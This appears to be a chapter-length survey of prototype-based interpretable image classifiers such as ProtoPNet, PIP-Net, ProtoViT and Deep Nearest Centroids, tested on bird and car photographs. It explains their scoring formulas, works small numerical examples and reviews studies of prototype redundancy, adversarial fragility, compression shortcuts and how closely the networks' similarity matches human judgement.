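Two thousand prototypes are too many for anyone to inspect, and many species have similar parts. *ProtoPShare* (2020) starts with a trained network and merges prototypes from different species so that several species can share one. It treats two prototypes as similar if they give similar scores across the training images, even if they lie far apart in latent space. This makes sense because a prototype's position matters only through its effect on the scores, which is also why the workshop's centroids could move without changing any label.

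The paper adapts the projection theorem to merging. Under similar conditions, each prototype the program replaces lowers its species' total by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), which is between 0.69 and 0.81 points. Replacing three could lower the total by up to about 2.4 points. The bound can be used to check a proposed merger, but it is again a worst case.

ProtoPool, a 2022 design, learns during training which prototypes the species share, instead of merging prototypes afterwards. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe its two main changes. It assigns prototypes from a common pool to species using a technique that makes nearly yes-or-no choices but still allows gradual training. It also replaces the highest score with a "focal" similarity, which is the highest score minus the average over all patches. If sky scores 3 in every patch of a 7 by 7 grid, its focal similarity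 is 3 − 3 = 0. If a head scores 3 in one patch and 0 in the other 48, the result is 3 − 3/49, or about 2.94. This discourages prototypes that match a uniform background, although a distinctive branch could still score highly.

In ProtoPNet, a matching patch comes from a bird of the species it supports. When species share a pool of prototypes, a wing from one species can count in favour of another, so the display shows which parts a bird has more directly than which species it resembles. This is closer to a field guide, in which several species have a white wing bar, but a reader needs to know which species each prototype supports.

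### A path through a tree

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) reduces the reader's work in another way. Its model, ProtoTree, arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the model chooses a branch by checking whether one prototype is present in the image. The explanation for a single bird is the path from the top of the tree to a leaf.

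The paper reports higher accuracy than ProtoPNet on both birds and cars, with about a tenth as many prototypes (around 200 for the birds). Seven yes-or-no questions can separate at most 128 outcomes, so a tree for 200 species needs at least one path with eight or more questions. Eight comparisons are much easier to follow than a sum over 2,000 scores.

The tree brings back the reasoning that ProtoPNet's third stage tries to remove, because many steps on a path record that a part is absent. A picture of the missing part shows what the model checked for, but nothing in the photograph corresponds to it. An early wrong turn may also be hard to undo, whereas ProtoPNet adds up its comparisons, so good matches can outweigh a bad one.

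The paper combined five trees to come close to the accuracy of the best opaque models of the time. Together they still had fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but a full explanation required following five paths. The paper calls a single tree "fully simulatable", meaning that a person could work through it by hand. A person can follow the route once the similarity scores are known, but predicting those scores from the pictures is harder.

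### Scoring without projection

A prototype is hard to interpret if it responds to a beak in one photograph and a twig in another. *PIP-Net* (2023) addresses this by training the prototypes before the classifier. During that training, it makes two altered versions of each image, for instance with different colours, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype.

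According to Baniecki and Biecek, the network gives each patch a list of values, one per prototype, that add up to 1. For every patch, the alignment loss multiplies the two versions' lists entry by entry, adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm of the total. With two prototypes, if both versions have the values 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the second version has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the total is 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. Assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype would also give a low alignment loss, so another term penalises prototypes that never appear in a batch of images.

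For each prototype, the classifier then takes the highest value over all patches, which is near 1 if the part is present and near 0 if it is not. It multiplies these values by weights that can't be negative, and a further term pushes most of the weights to zero. The presence of a few parts therefore raises a species' score, and no part can lower it. This keeps the explanation short and avoids both the negative weights of ProtoPNet and the "absent" branches of ProtoTree.

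PIP-Net can also abstain when an image is unlike its training data, which would suit the eleven-centimetre tile. If none of the relevant prototypes is present, every class gets a score close to zero. But the values for each patch always add up to 1 across the prototypes, even when the patch is unfamiliar. The model abstains if those values are spread thinly over many prototypes or fall on ones that no class uses. If an unfamiliar object happens to fit a relevant prototype, it raises the class score like any other match.

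PIP-Net has no projection step, so its prototypes are not stored patches. The program illustrates each prototype with training patches that score highly for it. These patches show what the prototype tends to respond to, but the network does not compare the new image with them. "This looks like that" is therefore less literally true than in ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's prototypes may still match human perception better, but that would need to be tested in experiments with people.

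### Transformers and angles

ProtoViT, from 2024, replaces the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information among all of them. Each prototype consists of up to four small patches, which the program matches one by one to patches in the new image. This lets a prototype adapt when a bird has turned its head and its parts have moved relative to each other. ProtoViT keeps the projection step, so its prototypes correspond to real training patches. But because the network exchanges information among patches, the numbers for one patch may also reflect the rest of the image.

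For each matched pair, ProtoViT computes the cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so with four pairs the total lies between −4 and 4. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, although their squared distance is 5. If the program first scales every list to length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures rank the patches in the same order. Switching from squared distance to cosine similarity therefore matters because it ignores the overall strength of a patch's features.

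Cosine similarity may account for part of the progress that researchers have credited to new designs. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) replaced the original ProtoPNet's distance with cosine similarity and searched systematically for good training settings. These changes were enough to match the best accuracy reported for such models on the bird photographs, and the paper concludes that earlier gains "may be misattributed". Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, add that these networks are very sensitive to their training settings and that cosine similarity makes the original ProtoPNet much less so. When a paper reports that a new design is more accurate than ProtoPNet, it is therefore worth checking how carefully ProtoPNet was tuned and whether both models used the same backbone.

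### Prototypes added to a finished network

All these designs require training a special network. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) instead produces prototypes for an ordinary image classifier without changing its predictions. An earlier method, EPIC, did this by searching a dataset for suitable image patches. ProDG creates its prototypes with an image generator, so it needs no access to the data, which could help when the training images are confidential medical records.

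An ordinary classifier's features are hard to illustrate because each visual property usually affects many of them. ProDG looks for a rotation of the latent space that makes each feature correspond to one property. It measures this by purity, the value of one feature divided by the length of the vector of all features at that image position. If a patch has feature values (3, 4), the vector's length is 5 and the purity of the second feature is 0.8. Rotating (3, 4) to (0, 5) keeps the length the same but raises the purity to 1. ProDG alternates between improving the rotation and adjusting the generator's instructions to produce images with high purity for each feature.

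Rotating the features would normally change the predictions, so ProDG applies the reverse rotation to the classifier's final weights, which keeps every class score the same. For a new image, ProDG calculates how much each rotated feature contributes to the predicted class and shows generated images for the features that contribute most.

The rotation leaves accuracy unchanged by construction, a guarantee that none of the networks trained with prototypes has. But every rotation does this, including ones that would lead to quite different pictures, so accuracy can't determine which to use. Similarly, when two steroids always rise and fall together, accuracy can't determine how to divide the relevance weight between them. The classifier also never compares the new photograph with the generated images. They illustrate features that contributed to its score, and their appearance depends partly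 on the generator's training.

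## Deep Nearest Centroids: class centres inside large neural networks

An ordinary image network ends with a layer of weights that turns its latent features into class scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, remove that layer and label each image by its distance to stored class centres. They tested the result, Deep Nearest Centroids (DNC), on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a much larger task than telling 200 bird species apart. DNC compares whole images, so each centre stands for a kind of photograph rather than a part such as a wing or a beak.

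### Four centres per class

DNC has four centres, or sub-centroids, for each ImageNet class. Training repeats these steps on small batches of images:

- The backbone turns each image into a list of features, 2,048 numbers in one version.
- The program finds the nearest centre in every class, converts the distances into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in few-shot classification, and adjusts the backbone to make the right label more probable.
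- Within each class, the program sorts the images into four clusters and moves each centre slightly towards the average of its cluster.

A batch of 256 images can't include all 1,000 classes, so the program also clusters the stored features of up to 256,000 recent images. The update for a centre p and a new cluster average x̄ is

p ← 0.999 p + 0.001 x̄

Each centre is therefore a running average, and about half its value comes from the last 700 updates. Using only the latest average would make the centres change abruptly. In a test on a larger backbone, accuracy fell from 77.80 to 73.82 per cent when only the latest average was used.

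Learning vector quantization moves its prototypes to reduce classification errors. In DNC, each centre only follows the average of its cluster, and training reduces errors by changing the backbone instead. The centres are therefore representative prototypes, but in a latent space that training has shaped to separate the classes.

The centres are a less reliable guide to the varieties within a class, because the clustering method hides rare ones. It aims for clusters of equal size, which stops all the images from ending up in one. Suppose a class has four centres and 1,200 photographs, 60 of which show chicks. Each centre represents about 300 photographs, so even if all the chicks fall into one cluster, 240 adults join them and dominate the average. The size restriction does help the classifier. On a set of small photographs, this method gave 95.78 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.88 for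 k-means, which doesn't restrict cluster size.

### Centres that are real photographs

To get centres that people can look at, Wang and colleagues trained a version as usual for 90 rounds and then replaced each centre with the features of the closest training image. The backbone kept training for the last ten rounds, and each centre changed only as its image's features did. ProtoPNet also replaces its prototypes with real examples, but it compares patches, while this version lets a user look at the four whole photographs that represent a class.

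| Last step of the network | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layer of weights | 76.20% |
| Four averages per class | 76.49% |
| Four real photographs per class | 76.37% |

Using real photographs instead of averages lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, about as much as the results varied between training runs. With averages, DNC beat the ordinary layer by 0.24 to 0.32 points on the four main backbones. These gains are small but consistent, and they depend on having several centres per class. On one backbone, a single centre per class gave 77.31 per cent, slightly below the ordinary layer's 77.52, while four gave 77.80.

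Wang and colleagues write the decision as a rule: an image is classified as a goose if it is more similar to one of the four goose photographs than to every representative of every other class. The rule is faithful and includes the rival prototypes, but for geese it contains 4 × 3,996 = 15,984 comparisons. In practice, the display shows only the closest photograph from each of the four highest-scoring classes. In one example, white wolf and kuvasz, a white breed of dog, had similar scores, and the network chose the wrong one. A user can see which two photographs the decision was between but not, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, how the network turned the images into features. They suggest that such displays could help people to trust the network in high-stakes uses, but they didn't test this with users.

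### How ordinary networks come to have class centres

Replacing the last layer may change less than it seems to. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when an ordinary classifier goes on training after it already labels almost all its training images correctly. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The features of all training images in a class contract towards the class mean.
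- Measured from the average of all the classes, the class means become equally long and equally far apart.
- The weights of the last layer line up with these means.
- The network's labels come to agree with the nearest-centroid rule.

The last part follows from the two before it. The nearest-centroid rule gives each class the score μ·x − ½‖μ‖². If all the means are equally long, ½‖μ‖² is the same for every class, so only μ·x affects the decision. This is a weighted sum with the class mean as its weights. Once the last layer's weights have lined up with the means, it computes the same sum, up to scale. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With 200 classes, the angle between any two means is about 90.3 degrees.

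Such a network can therefore be described by its class centres, even if its designers never intended it to have any. Wang and colleagues criticise the ordinary layer for having abstract weights that don't show how the network reaches a decision. After neural collapse, however, those weights are rescaled class means, so they are as meaningful as a set of centroids. This may partly explain why accuracy barely changed when DNC replaced the layer.

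### What a single point leaves out

If a network maps every photograph of a goose to the point (1, 0), the class centre is also (1, 0), and every photograph is at distance zero from it. When a program looks for the closest photograph to display, they all tie. It might show a goose on a lake, and a viewer might conclude that water matters. Another tie-breaking rule would illustrate the same network with a goose in a field. The centre identifies the class but doesn't show what its members have in common. Since all the class means are equally far apart, it also doesn't show that a goose is more like a swan than like a lorry.

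Real networks only approach this limit, and new images need not land on the centres. But an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much detail an ordinary network can lose before reaching the limit. They trained an ordinary network and DNC on small photographs of 100 kinds of thing, using only 20 broad labels, then checked how often an image's nearest neighbour in latent space showed the same kind of thing. The two networks were about equally accurate on the broad labels, at 86.21 per cent for the ordinary network and 86.33 per cent for DNC. On the 100 finer kinds, the nearest neighbour matched 53.22 per cent of the time for the ordinary network and 67.46 per cent for DNC.

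Having several centres per class thus seems to preserve differences that aren't needed to predict the broad labels. But the experiment did not examine the centres themselves, so it doesn't show that any of them represents a kind that a person would recognise.

### Ten prototypes for the same wing

Part-prototype networks are meant to avoid the problem by storing several parts of each class, but their prototypes are often redundant. Lin and Wright (2026) show in *Diverse by Design* that six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for one species matched nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten fell on the background.

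In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute duplicate prototypes to neural collapse. They argue that if training drives every patch of a class to the class mean, that mean is also the best place for each of the class's prototypes. All ten prototypes would then amount to one, like the duplicate pair that ProtoPNet used for the common tern.

The argument has a gap, because neural collapse describes the features that enter the last layer, and in an ordinary network these usually summarise the whole image. Averages over an image's patches can contract without the patches themselves becoming more alike. For example, a bird with patches (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same average as a bird whose patches are both (1, 1). Jia and colleagues tested their remedy but did not track whether patches contract during training. Lin and Wright give a simpler explanation, that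 the usual training objective doesn't reward prototypes for being different. If a wing pattern separates a species well, several prototypes can reduce the training loss by matching it.

### Prototypes at right angles

In March 2026, Jia and colleagues posted a remedy called Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP). It requires the prototypes of each class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another, so two prototypes of the same class can never coincide. The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold, and the program corrects the prototypes after every training step to keep them on it.

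AMP multiplies a patch by a prototype, feature by feature, adds up the products and squares the result. A patch with features (3, 4) scores 9 against the prototype (1, 0) and 16 against (0, 1). The network takes each prototype's highest score over all patches, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results. During training, small weights shrink to exactly zero, so their prototypes no longer affect the total. Each class starts with ten prototypes, but after training most bird photographs use three and most car photographs use four.

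Keeping the prototypes at right angles is not enough to determine which ones the network learns. As with ProDG, rotating them can change the pictures without changing the total. For example, with prototypes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same patch (3, 4) scores 25 and 0, which still adds up to 25 if the weights are equal. AMP therefore has two more penalties, one for prototypes that respond all over the image and one for prototypes that respond in the same places. Squaring also removes the sign, so a patch with features (−3, −4) would match as well as its exact opposite, (3, 4).

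AMP classified 88.4 per cent of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.0 for ProtoPNet and 85.1 for the ordinary network with the same backbone. Without the right-angle requirement, its accuracy fell to 85.2 per cent. Its consistency, a measure of how reliably each prototype lands on the same labelled body part in different photographs, fell from 76.8 to 65.0. These drops support the requirement, but consistency does not measure redundancy, because ten prototypes that always landed on the beak would be perfectly consistent.

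Fifty people also rated the explanations on whether they showed varied parts, gave enough evidence and avoided clutter, and preferred AMP to ProtoPNet and one other network. They did not have to predict the network's decisions, and the recipe experiment suggested that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to how well they use it.

### Fixed axes and competition for places

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026) fixes its prototypes in advance instead of learning them. It reserves five axes of the latent space for each class, or 1,000 axes for the 200 bird species. Each prototype is a vector with a 1 on one axis and 0 on all the others. The vector contains no information about birds, so any meaning it has comes from what the backbone learns to put on that axis.

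For each patch, the network computes 1,000 values, one per axis, that add up to 1, so a higher value on one axis leaves less for the others. It keeps each axis's highest value over all patches and scales the resulting list to length 1. The target for a class is an equal mixture of its five axes, with a value of 1/√5, or about 0.447, on each. The cosine similarity to this target is 1 when all the evidence is spread evenly over the right five axes, but only 0.447 when it is all on one of them, so an image scores higher if it matches all five prototypes rather than just one.

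Training pulls every image of a class towards one target, much as in neural collapse, but the five values can still come from different parts of the image.

Carretero and colleagues measure redundancy by counting how many different patches the prototypes of a class select in an image:

collapse = 1 − (different patches − 1)/(prototypes − 1)

Five prototypes that select two patches have a collapse of 1 − 1/4 = 75 per cent. Without competition between the axes, the average collapse on the bird photographs was 77.3 per cent, even though the prototypes were at right angles. Competition reduced this to 1.7 per cent. So prototypes can point in different directions in latent space and still respond to the same place in the photograph, as both of AMP's did to the patch (3, 4). These results don't refute AMP, which works differently and has its own penalty for overlap.

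The problem may not show up in accuracy. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, removing the competition raised accuracy from 86.9 to 87.2 per cent, but collapse rose from 4.9 to 93.6 per cent.

The competition doesn't prevent axes from sharing a patch either. If all the other axes stay at zero, five axes with a value of 0.2 each at the same patch give the same list, after scaling, as five axes with a value of 1, each at its own patch. The low collapse score is therefore an experimental result, not a consequence of the design. The score also counts neighbouring patches as different, although both may show the same wing. When Carretero and colleagues increased the number of prototypes to ten per class, a few began to respond to uninformative regions, including background.

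### Coverage and diversity

Lin and Wright, whose paper appeared in September, check the prototypes against 15 labelled body parts. Their network, Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL), has ten attention heads, each combining information from across the image in its own way. Each species has one prototype per head. A training penalty discourages a head's output from matching prototypes that belong to other heads. An optional second penalty discourages prototypes from responding to the background, but it requires an outline of the bird in every training image.

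They assign a prototype to a body part if its active region covers more than a fifth of that part. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that match some part, P, with the share of parts that some prototype matches, R:

coverage = 2PR/(P + R)

If eight of ten prototypes match parts, but only six of the 15 parts have a match, P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and coverage is 0.53. The other measure is

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance)/2

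where redundancy is the overlap between prototypes on the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts.

| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| DAPL with background penalty | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |

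PixPNet, a variant that ties prototypes more closely to individual pixels, has the most diverse prototypes, but they match few of the labelled parts. This is why one needs to measure both diversity and coverage. DAPL balances the two best, although its coverage is practically the same as ProtoPShare's. More than half of DAPL's gain in diversity over ProtoPNet came from the background penalty, which uses the birds' outlines, rather than from the attention heads.

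The accuracy and consistency figures in the three 2026 papers are not comparable, because the papers used different backbones and test procedures. ProtoPNet's accuracy on the bird photographs is 84.0 per cent in Jia and colleagues' paper, 79.2 in Carretero and colleagues' and 76.13 in Lin and Wright's. Its consistency is 56.0 in Jia and colleagues' paper and 28.3 in Carretero and colleagues'.

More varied prototypes describe a bird better, but they can make a decision harder to understand. Suppose two species differ only in a wing bar, and the network has one prototype for each of ten body parts of each species. Nine of the parts add the same number of points to both species' totals, so the choice depends only on the wing bar. A viewer who sees ten good matches for the winning species could easily mistake them for ten reasons to prefer it. Showing the difference between the two species' points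 for each part would prevent this, because nine of the ten differences would be zero.

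## When the network's similarity differs from a person's

Prototypes that cover more of a bird help only viewers who can see why the network matches them to a new photograph. In *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network rates as similar exactly those pairs of image patches that look similar to a human.

When one person tells another that "this looks like that," the explanation is informative if the listener finds the two things similar for the same reasons as the speaker. If a network matches them for other reasons, the viewer would have to find those reasons in its latent features, which have no readable meaning.

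The condition can fail when the network matches patches that look different to a person, or when it doesn't match patches that look the same. Hoffmann and colleagues designed a test for each kind of failure. No network is likely to satisfy the condition for every pair of patches, and two people would probably disagree about some pairs too, so the practical question is how often the condition fails and on what kinds of image.

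### A head prototype on a stomach

For both tests, they trained ProtoPNets on the photographs of 200 bird species with three different backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19.

The first test starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly and a prototype that it finds in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A program then looks for a small change to the photograph that makes this difference as large as possible:

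average similarity at a new place − average similarity at the original place

The program takes 40 steps, each changing a pixel by up to 2 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. No pixel may end up more than 8 levels from its original value, and the program alters only the regions that matter for the two places. A person can't see the change. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had on the head. The network still labelled the bird correctly, so a reader couldn't tell from the label that the explanation had become absurd.

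Most of the evidence is successful examples, but an appendix gives a count. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, the program tried to move the five best-matching prototypes. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of them then scored higher somewhere else than at its original place. This happened for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. The criterion is looser than the examples suggest, because the new place could be a neighbouring patch that shows the same head. The count therefore shows that matches are easy to move, but not how often they can be moved somewhere absurd.

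The test shows that building an explanation into a network doesn't protect the explanation from small, carefully chosen changes to the image. It doesn't show that prototypes make a network more fragile, because ordinary image networks are also vulnerable to such changes. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds images altered by these attacks to the training data. With ResNet-18, it reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0 per cent, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent. With ResNet-34, the success rate fell to 27.0 per cent and accuracy fell from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent. Few users would accept losing about 20 percentage points of accuracy to guard against an attack that may never happen.

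### Photographs that differ only in compression

In the second test, which involves no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, applied JPEG compression at 20 per cent quality to all photographs of those species, and trained new networks on the mixture. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint traces called artefacts. Real datasets can have a similar flaw if the images come from several sources, for example if one hospital supplies most of the healthy cases and another most of the sick ones.

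They then compared the scores for test photographs of the compressed species with and without compression. With compression, the prototypes matched sensible parts of the bird and had high scores. In the examples without compression, the score of the best-matching prototype fell sharply and other prototypes replaced it among the top matches, although the two versions look almost identical to a person.

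The accuracy figures suggest how much the networks relied on the artefacts:

| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The figures in the first column are higher than the 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 per cent that the same backbones reached without compressed photographs, presumably because the artefacts revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. The second column differs only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species. If each network was about equally accurate on both halves before, its accuracy on these species must have fallen to about 9 per cent with ResNet-18, 10 per cent with ResNet-34 and 18 per cent with VGG-19.

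The network had learned to use compression artefacts as a shortcut, and the explanations did not reveal it. As long as the artefacts were present, a viewer would see the head of one bird next to the head of another bird of the same species. Both the viewer and the network would rate these patches as similar, but for different reasons. Sensible-looking matches therefore can't establish that the network measures similarity the way people judge it. Testing this requires changing the suspected feature and checking whether the similarity score changes.

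This problem is easier to fix than the first one. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, whatever its species, compression no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3, 77.7 and 76.3 per cent, at most 1.9 points lower than with normal training. Compression still affected the similarity scores somewhat, but much less than before. However, a developer has to think of compression as a possible shortcut before they can apply this remedy.

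### Bird species explained with car parts

Baniecki and Biecek tested whether a network's prototypes have to show the kind of thing it classifies. They trained ProtoViT, the vision transformer with prototypes made of several small patches, to recognise the 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the patches from car photographs that had the most similar latent features, and fine-tuned the network for ten rounds. In a second version, the new prototypes came from 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species outside the original 200.

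The table shows the percentage of bird photographs that each network classified correctly:

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

With the CaiT backbone, using car parts lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds. With DeiT-Tiny, the smallest network, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The search for close matches was important. In a simpler version, Baniecki and Biecek assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and ran the normal projection step on them, which left far fewer candidate patches for each prototype. Accuracy in this version was 74.5 per cent with CaiT and 68.6 per cent with DeiT-Tiny.

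The replacement works because the network compares latent features, not the photographs. Suppose a wing patch has the features (3, 4) and a car door has the features (6, 8). Their cosine similarity is 1, so any new patch gets the same score against the door as against the wing. Swapping them changes the picture a viewer sees but not the predictions. Real car patches match the old prototypes only approximately, and fine-tuning makes up for some of the difference.

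A network's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its prototypes mean anything to a person. A reader who knows only that a prototype network identifies 85.7 per cent of birds can't tell whether its prototypes show feathers or headlights. Projecting a prototype onto a real image patch doesn't by itself make it meaningful either, because the patch can come from any collection of photographs with close enough features.

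The original bird prototypes could still be meaningful despite this experiment. The program chose car patches that were close to those prototypes, and some of the matches have an obvious basis. Blue parts of a lazuli bunting matched blue parts of cars, and car doors replaced a prototype that responded to black wings. If a prototype responds to blue, a blue feather is a reasonable picture of it, even though a blue door would work nearly as well in the network. The feather is misleading only if the viewer concludes that the network recognises feathers.

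Other matches are harder to interpret. The strongest evidence for one least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Both are round and shiny, which might explain the match, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that such explanations are guesses, because people tend to find a resemblance when they expect one. The same warning applies when both patches show birds. A plausible explanation is then even easier to find, and viewers have less reason to doubt it.

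Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The car experiment does not support a conclusion this strong, because it did not examine what each original prototype responded to. Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as wing colour, and then use these to predict the label. Nobody could replace a named feature with a car part in the same way. But in their original form, these models need people to label the features in the training data. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its explanation hides the real reason for a prediction.

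### Consistency and stability

In 2023, Qihan Huang and colleagues proposed two scores, consistency and stability, that measure across many photographs what the bird examples illustrate one at a time. The scores correspond roughly to the two directions of the condition. Consistency measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs. Stability measures whether it still matches the same part in a noisy copy of a photograph. A prototype that jumps from the beak to the foot in the noisy copy is unstable.

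Both scores depend on where a prototype lands, which does not always show what it responds to. The networks trained on compressed photographs could have high consistency if their prototypes always landed on heads, even though they relied on artefacts. A prototype that responds to blue anywhere on a bird would have low consistency, although a person could easily understand it. Neither score measures whether people find the matched patches similar, so researchers have to ask them.

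Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same backbone on four sets of photographs. To test how steady the prototypes were, they changed each image in several ways at once. They raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5 per cent, shifted the hue slightly, blurred the image, added 5 per cent noise and compressed it to a JPEG quality of 90 per cent. They then measured how far the best match moved on the grid of patches and how much its similarity score s changed:

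relative change = |s before − s after| / s before

A drop in score from 4 to 3, for example, is a relative change of 25 per cent. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in both position and score.

To measure consistency, Schlinge and colleagues drew a box around the region where each prototype was most active and recorded which labelled body parts fell inside it across the test photographs. They adapted this measure from Huang and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Consistency was low for all three networks and only slightly better for PIP-Net. Over the whole test set, the same prototype usually responded to several different parts, even though a match could look coherent in one photograph.

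The original evaluation of PIP-Net used a similar measure, called purity, but applied it only to the ten training images closest to each prototype. Its results were notably better than the consistency that Schlinge and colleagues found across the test set. The closest images are the most likely to resemble one another, so showing only the ten best matches can make a prototype seem more specific than it is. A random sample of the photographs in which the prototype influenced the decision would give a fairer impression.

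Another of their measures counts the prototypes that are active in a photograph, meaning that their score is more than a tenth of the highest score there. These are the results for the bird photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

In ProtoPNet, an average photograph was at least slightly similar to 1,348 prototypes, two thirds of the total. Many of these had little or no weight for the predicted species, but a person probably wouldn't say that one bird resembles so many pieces of other birds. From this and other measures, Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool mostly learned general colours and shapes instead of distinct body parts.

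They also tried removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes with Chen and colleagues' pruning procedure. It removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy to 69.1 per cent. The remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before, so the procedure did not reliably find the ones a person would want to remove.

In this comparison, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 per cent less accurate on the birds and cars than in their original papers, and PIP-Net was 8 per cent less accurate. Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's loss mainly to using a 7 by 7 grid of patches for every network, where the original PIP-Net used 28 by 28. The coarser grid may also have made it harder for a prototype to stay on one small part, so PIP-Net's consistency might improve with the original settings.

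### What PIP-Net's training can correct

PIP-Net's results fit how its designers tried to bring it closer to human perception. They trained the network to match altered versions of the same photograph. This addresses one direction of the condition, that the network should score patches as similar when they look alike to a person. The training should help with differences such as compression or lighting if the alterations include them.

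PIP-Net's training does less to keep things that look different to a person from sharing a prototype. A wing and a twig can share one and still earn the reward, as long as each stays with that prototype when the program changes its colours. The penalty for unused prototypes doesn't prevent this either. PIP-Net could therefore be very steady and still have low consistency, as Schlinge and colleagues found.

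In a more extreme case, Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on photographs of skin lesions and on X-rays of bones, then showed them the bird photographs to test whether they would abstain. On average, the networks treated about 65 per cent of the birds as familiar kinds of image, and they never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results in the original PIP-Net paper. The car experiment would not work on PIP-Net, which has no stored patches to replace, but its prototypes may still respond to things a person would not group together.

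### Showing several patches for each prototype

Even when two patches matched by a network also look alike to a person, a single pair doesn't show which feature produced the match. A match between two red throats could depend on the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes ProtoConcepts, which shows several training patches for each prototype so that viewers can look for what the patches share.

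To make this possible, ProtoConcepts turns each prototype from a point into a ball in latent space. In the version based on ProtoPNet, a patch gets ProtoPNet's usual score for its distance from the centre of the ball, up to a ceiling of

log((r + 1)/(r + ε))

where r sets the size of the ball. The ceiling applies when the squared distance is smaller than r. Suppose r is 0.5 and the small constant ε is negligible. Patches with squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 would score 2.40 and 1.25 in ProtoPNet, but in ProtoConcepts both score log 3, or about 1.10. Every training patch inside the ball is therefore an equally good illustration of the prototype, and the network doesn't need a projection step.

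During training, the program pulls patches from each image towards several prototypes of its species, instead of only the nearest one, so that each ball is likely to contain more than one patch. It also penalises large balls, because patches in a large ball may have little in common. If the balls are too small, many contain no training patches, and the program has to discard their prototypes because it can't illustrate them. In a version based on ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes, and accuracy was 81.5 per cent. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2 per cent. In nine comparisons on bird photographs, ProtoConcepts was between 0.9 points less accurate and 1.2 points more accurate than the corresponding network with one patch per prototype.

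The extra patches can help clarify what a prototype represents. ProtoPNet matched a male ruby-throated hummingbird's throat with a single patch of another red throat, which suggests that red was the reason for the match. The corresponding prototype in ProtoConcepts contained both red and grey throats, along with grey heads and white breasts, so red was not essential to it. That prototype seemed to represent the transition from the head to the body. But the two networks were trained separately, so this doesn't show what ProtoPNet's prototype responded to.

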